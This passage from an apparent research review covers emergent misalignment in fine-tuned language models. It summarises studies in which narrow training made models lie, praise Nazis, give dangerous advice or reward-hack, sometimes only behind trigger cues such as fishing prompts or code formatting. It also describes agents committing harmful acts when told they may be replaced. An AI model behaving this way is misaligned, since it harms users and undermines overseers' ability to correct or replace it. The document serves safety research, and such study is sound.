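| Agent | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Simulated drone | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 144.7 |
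| Simulated drone | Prepares for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Language model | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Language model | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The language model, a Llama with 1 billion parameters, handled customer records in a simulated browser. The safe teacher would warn the user about an invalid email address, for example, before going on. The model imitated both teachers about equally well on training tasks. On new tasks, its error hardly rose when it imitated the careless teacher but rose by more than half when it imitated the safe one.

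An imitation error isn't necessarily an unsafe act, so the table doesn't show how often the agents caused harm. The experiments also cover only learning by imitation, and a model this small may generalize worse than a large one. Still, they give a plausible reason why more examples of the same kind may not be enough, as Anthropic also found. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations that simplify the relation between a task and its safe execution. Explaining why an action is wrong might help do this, though neither team tested that. Dangerous situations also tend to be rare in training data, and a model with limited memory may merge rare contexts with common ones.

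### Narrow training with broad effects

The second problem is clearest in emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the original team fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

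Two control datasets help explain this result. Models trained on secure code behaved normally, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. Models also seemed normal after training on the same insecure code in a dataset where users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Since the code was identical, the difference must have come from what providing it implied about the assistant. An assistant that secretly gives people insecure code is probably willing to harm them in other ways, and the model trained on the original dataset behaved like such an assistant.

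Researchers have since produced the effect in many other ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, list training on incorrect advice in several fields and training that rewards cheating on otherwise harmless tasks. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, produced it by training models to stop refusing requests in one narrow area.

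One variant needed no harmful examples. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. When the team later asked the model its name in that format, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time, and it also became broadly misaligned. Many people like Wagner, but the 90 answers together fit one man, whom the model knew about from pretraining. The model apparently identified a likely source of the text and continued as that source, much as Gibson's transformers recognized a known Markov chain from a short sample.

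### How robust the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with versions trained on secure code. They asked the models to complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun. But only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were reliably worse after training on insecure code in both runs. Schreiber and Goldstein did reproduce the effect in GPT-4o. They note that the original team's best-known figure, 20%, came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

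Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets, using about 3,200 questions on eight kinds of misbehavior. They left out any questions from the same field as the fine-tuning data. This follows a stricter definition of the effect from Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*. Their score is the rise in a model's rate of misbehavior as a share of the largest rise possible:

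score = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 therefore scores 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both extremes may be misleading. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect this loss of ability. The fine-tuning method applied to only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture and may have had little effect on it.

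These results show no clear relation between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. Differences in the training data may explain some of the conflict. Insecure code was a weak trigger in Domingues's experiments, with an average rate of zero on the eight original questions, so perhaps only very large models respond to it clearly, while other datasets affected much smaller models.

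The measured rate of misalignment also depends on how researchers score the answers. In *Position*, a 2026 critique of misalignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues rescored the same set of answers with different AI judges and cutoffs, and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but odd material. Training on unpopular tastes in art and design led to a rate of 5.88%, and training on toilet humor led to 4.52%. A rate of about 5% after harmful training may therefore not be due to the harm in the data.

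Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, criticize a different claim, that a little good data quickly cures the problem. They trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model, and in one setup it stayed well-behaved when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the apparent protection largely disappeared, and training on more risky advice made the model misaligned again.

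These studies leave little doubt that emergent misalignment happens, since every team that fine-tuned models on harmful data reproduced it in at least some of those models. But they cast doubt on any general figure for how common it is, and on comparisons between studies that used different questions or judges.

### Bad behavior behind familiar cues

The two problems can also occur together. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when the user said "I feel bored on a fishing trip" instead of "on a road trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model had learned something broader than poisoning fish, but this showed only when the prompt involved the sea or fishing.

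Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar effect. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests. When the researchers asked for each answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3%. The control data with legitimate requests for insecure code also caused some misalignment, though it had seemed harmless. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose, while GPT-4o models rarely did.

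Some of these cues work through their wording, regardless of their meaning. The team repeated the Hitler experiment with an instruction added in training, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which was meant to explain the strange answers. After this training, most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without the instruction, but they nearly always did with it. They also did so in a substantial share of answers when given an instruction with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied widely between training runs, and a second instruction that the team tried had this effect only in very similar wording.

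Most of these models would have passed standard tests. Developers usually combine many kinds of data, so a few bad examples in a large, mostly good training set may also produce a model that passes those tests but behaves unsafely on some prompts. Safe answers to general questions are weak evidence that a model is safe on prompts that resemble the bad examples.

### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

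A model fine-tuned only on code examples can learn to be bad in general. Anna Soligo and colleagues have argued that this general solution is easier than one limited to the training topic. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that Soligo's group found it more efficient and more stable.

The odd-or-even task shows how this could be. Suppose a developer takes a working two-state machine and retrains it on reversed answers, but only for strings that begin with a 1. Swapping the labels "even" and "odd" fits all the new examples and still takes two states, but it also makes the machine wrong about strings that begin with a 0. Reversing only the intended answers takes a third state, because the machine has to treat the first digit differently. Nothing in the retraining data favors the three-state machine, so retraining produces the simpler one.

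A model that gives bad advice only about money has to identify the topic first, which a model that gives bad advice about everything doesn't need to do. Learning to give bad advice about everything is especially easy if pretraining has already taught the model what a harmful speaker sounds like. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that adding a single direction to the activations of a model with no harmful fine-tuning made it more misaligned the more strongly the direction was added, while its answers stayed fluent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important attention heads were the same in every narrow fine-tune it examined. Both results suggest that different kinds of bad data strengthen something the models have in common.

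Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could easily reach a narrow solution instead. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice using 29 different learning-rate schedules. None produced a model that had learned the advice equally well but behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. This fits Soligo's argument, but it covers only one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule is a fairly weak way to search for a different solution.

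The fish recipes are more informative. Models learned to behave well on general questions once the data included examples of good behavior as well as bad. This is like adding strings that begin with a 0, with their correct answers, to the digit task, so that only the three-state machine still fits. So the general solution is easier only if the data doesn't contradict it. Even when the data rules it out, the narrower solution may not be what the developers want, as the fishing trip shows.

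Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and looked for the last one that was not measurably worse than its secure counterpart. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the insecure coding task. If the general solution is easier, we might expect broad misalignment to appear earlier, but a solution that takes longer to learn can still prevail if it is more efficient, which is how one leading theory explains grokking. The late appearance may also partly reflect the choice of score. Zhang and colleagues found that broad misalignment usually grew steadily as the training loss fell, and the loss can keep falling after the coding score has leveled off.

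Stopping training early would have avoided misalignment in five of the seven runs where it appeared, while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. This helps only developers who know what to test for, since a model stopped early could pass a test of general questions and still misbehave in response to a familiar cue.

### Same examples, different values

If several rules fit the fine-tuning data, which one the model learns can depend on what it learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using fine-tuning data that expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they value affordable things, favor American things or just like certain cheeses.

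Before this fine-tuning, the team trained two copies of a Llama model on different synthetic documents. One set attributed the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to a fondness for America. The team then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese data. The first came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese data showed these values less strongly, so the fine-tuning contributed.

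The experiment shows that the fine-tuning examples alone don't determine what a model learns from them. Two developers could use the same data, see the same behavior on cheese, and end up with models that behave differently on other topics. The experiment is weaker evidence that models can infer a rule from examples, because the documents stated why the assistant preferred those cheeses. The models only had to connect the examples to an explanation they had already been trained on, much as Wu's models connected facts learned by rote to the meaning of "mother".

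The method also reduced harmful acts by AI agents, a more serious problem. Li and colleagues wrote a document explaining how an AI should respond to its own replacement and why. They trained two Qwen models on synthetic texts about it, then on ordinary conversations that demonstrated the same principles. In tests where an agent discovers that the company may replace it, the rate of harmful acts fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written-out reasoning, without the earlier texts, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%.

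When the team increased the number of fine-tuning conversations to 80,000, the second model did almost equally well with and without the early texts, but only if the conversations included reasoning. The texts may mainly reduce the amount of fine-tuning data needed, although both versions scored so close to zero that the test could no longer distinguish them.

Li and colleagues also compared documents that stated five rules with and without reasons. After training on the rules alone, one model reinterpreted them to justify harmful acts in 20% of cases. Explaining the values behind the rules reduced this to 2%. Adding more detailed rules instead, to the same total length, reduced it only to 12%. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit of giving reasons, at least for this kind of mistake.

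### Data quality, pretraining and forgetting

Anthropic's results could have explanations other than the value of ethical reasoning, most obviously the quality of the responses. The last step in making the advice data was to have Claude rewrite every response with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Rewriting can change a response's tone, thoroughness and length as well as its reasoning. Rao's experiments show how easily length alone can mislead, and giving each dataset the same number of transcripts doesn't control for length. A better comparison would pair the reasoned refusals with equally long and careful refusals that discuss only practical matters.

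Most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools, so Kutasov and colleagues believe that in the agent tests the model relied on what it had learned from pretraining text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on only 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehavior, although the stories contained no demonstrations in the chat format.

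Documents that only describe a behavior can also make a model worse. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents about reward hacking, or getting a high score on a task by violating its intent. One set of documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking and another described it as free of it, but neither showed it happening. In a small Claude model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. Realistic later training removed the worst effects and weakened the rest. In Kutasov's experiments, by contrast, the benefits of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, which pushed in the same direction as the documents.

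Emergent misalignment, too, may partly be a return to pretrained behavior. Fine-tuning on anything unusual can erode a model's earlier safety training, and the behavior that remains may look like a new bad character. In most of Zhang and colleagues' larger comparisons, questions that the pretrained model answered harmfully were somewhat more likely to get harmful answers after narrow fine-tuning, with an average correlation of about 0.3. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that behaved better initially deteriorated more. Gupta's results with harmless data also support this explanation.

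But forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had asked for, had just as much opportunity to forget, yet neither group became misaligned in standard tests. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* places more emphasis on the data. It found that misalignment spreads more readily between prompts with a similar underlying structure, which would also help explain why an answer formatted as code is such an effective cue.

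### Storage and merging

None of these experiments measured how many bits a model stored about its fine-tuning examples or which situations it treated as equivalent. The evidence doesn't show that the behavior that failed to transfer was memorized or that the behavior that transferred was understood. Claude's test scenarios resembled its training scenarios but weren't copies of them, so a model that had only stored the transcripts would have had no stored answer to retrieve. The model that reached 3% had generalized to new scenarios of the same type. Its failure on wider audits is like that of the machine that stops after ten digits, which follows a rule that covers too few cases.

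A rough calculation suggests that emergent misalignment requires little storage. In one setup, Rao and colleagues left a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model unchanged and trained only a minimal adapter, a small addition to a weight matrix. The adapter had one adjustable number for each of the matrix's inputs and outputs, or at most about 19,000 in a model of this size. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could hold about 68,000 bits, or 11 bits for each of the 6,000 risky answers, about enough to record one word of each. The model still became broadly misaligned. The 3.6 figure comes from whole models trained from scratch and may not apply to adapters, but a change this small probably worked by shifting the model's general behavior.

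There is even less evidence about merging. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved a model's activations in similar directions for training prompts and unrelated test prompts. The model may have come to treat the two alike, but the activations for two groups of prompts can also move in parallel and stay as far apart as before.

Researchers could measure both with existing methods. They could train two models on separate halves of Anthropic's refusals to estimate roughly how much each had memorized from individual transcripts, then repeat the test on the advice data for comparison. Swapping activations between a familiar temptation and an unfamiliar one would show whether the model responds to both in the same way. If the models memorized equally little from the two datasets, memorization could not explain why one kind of training generalized so much better to new situations than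 the other.
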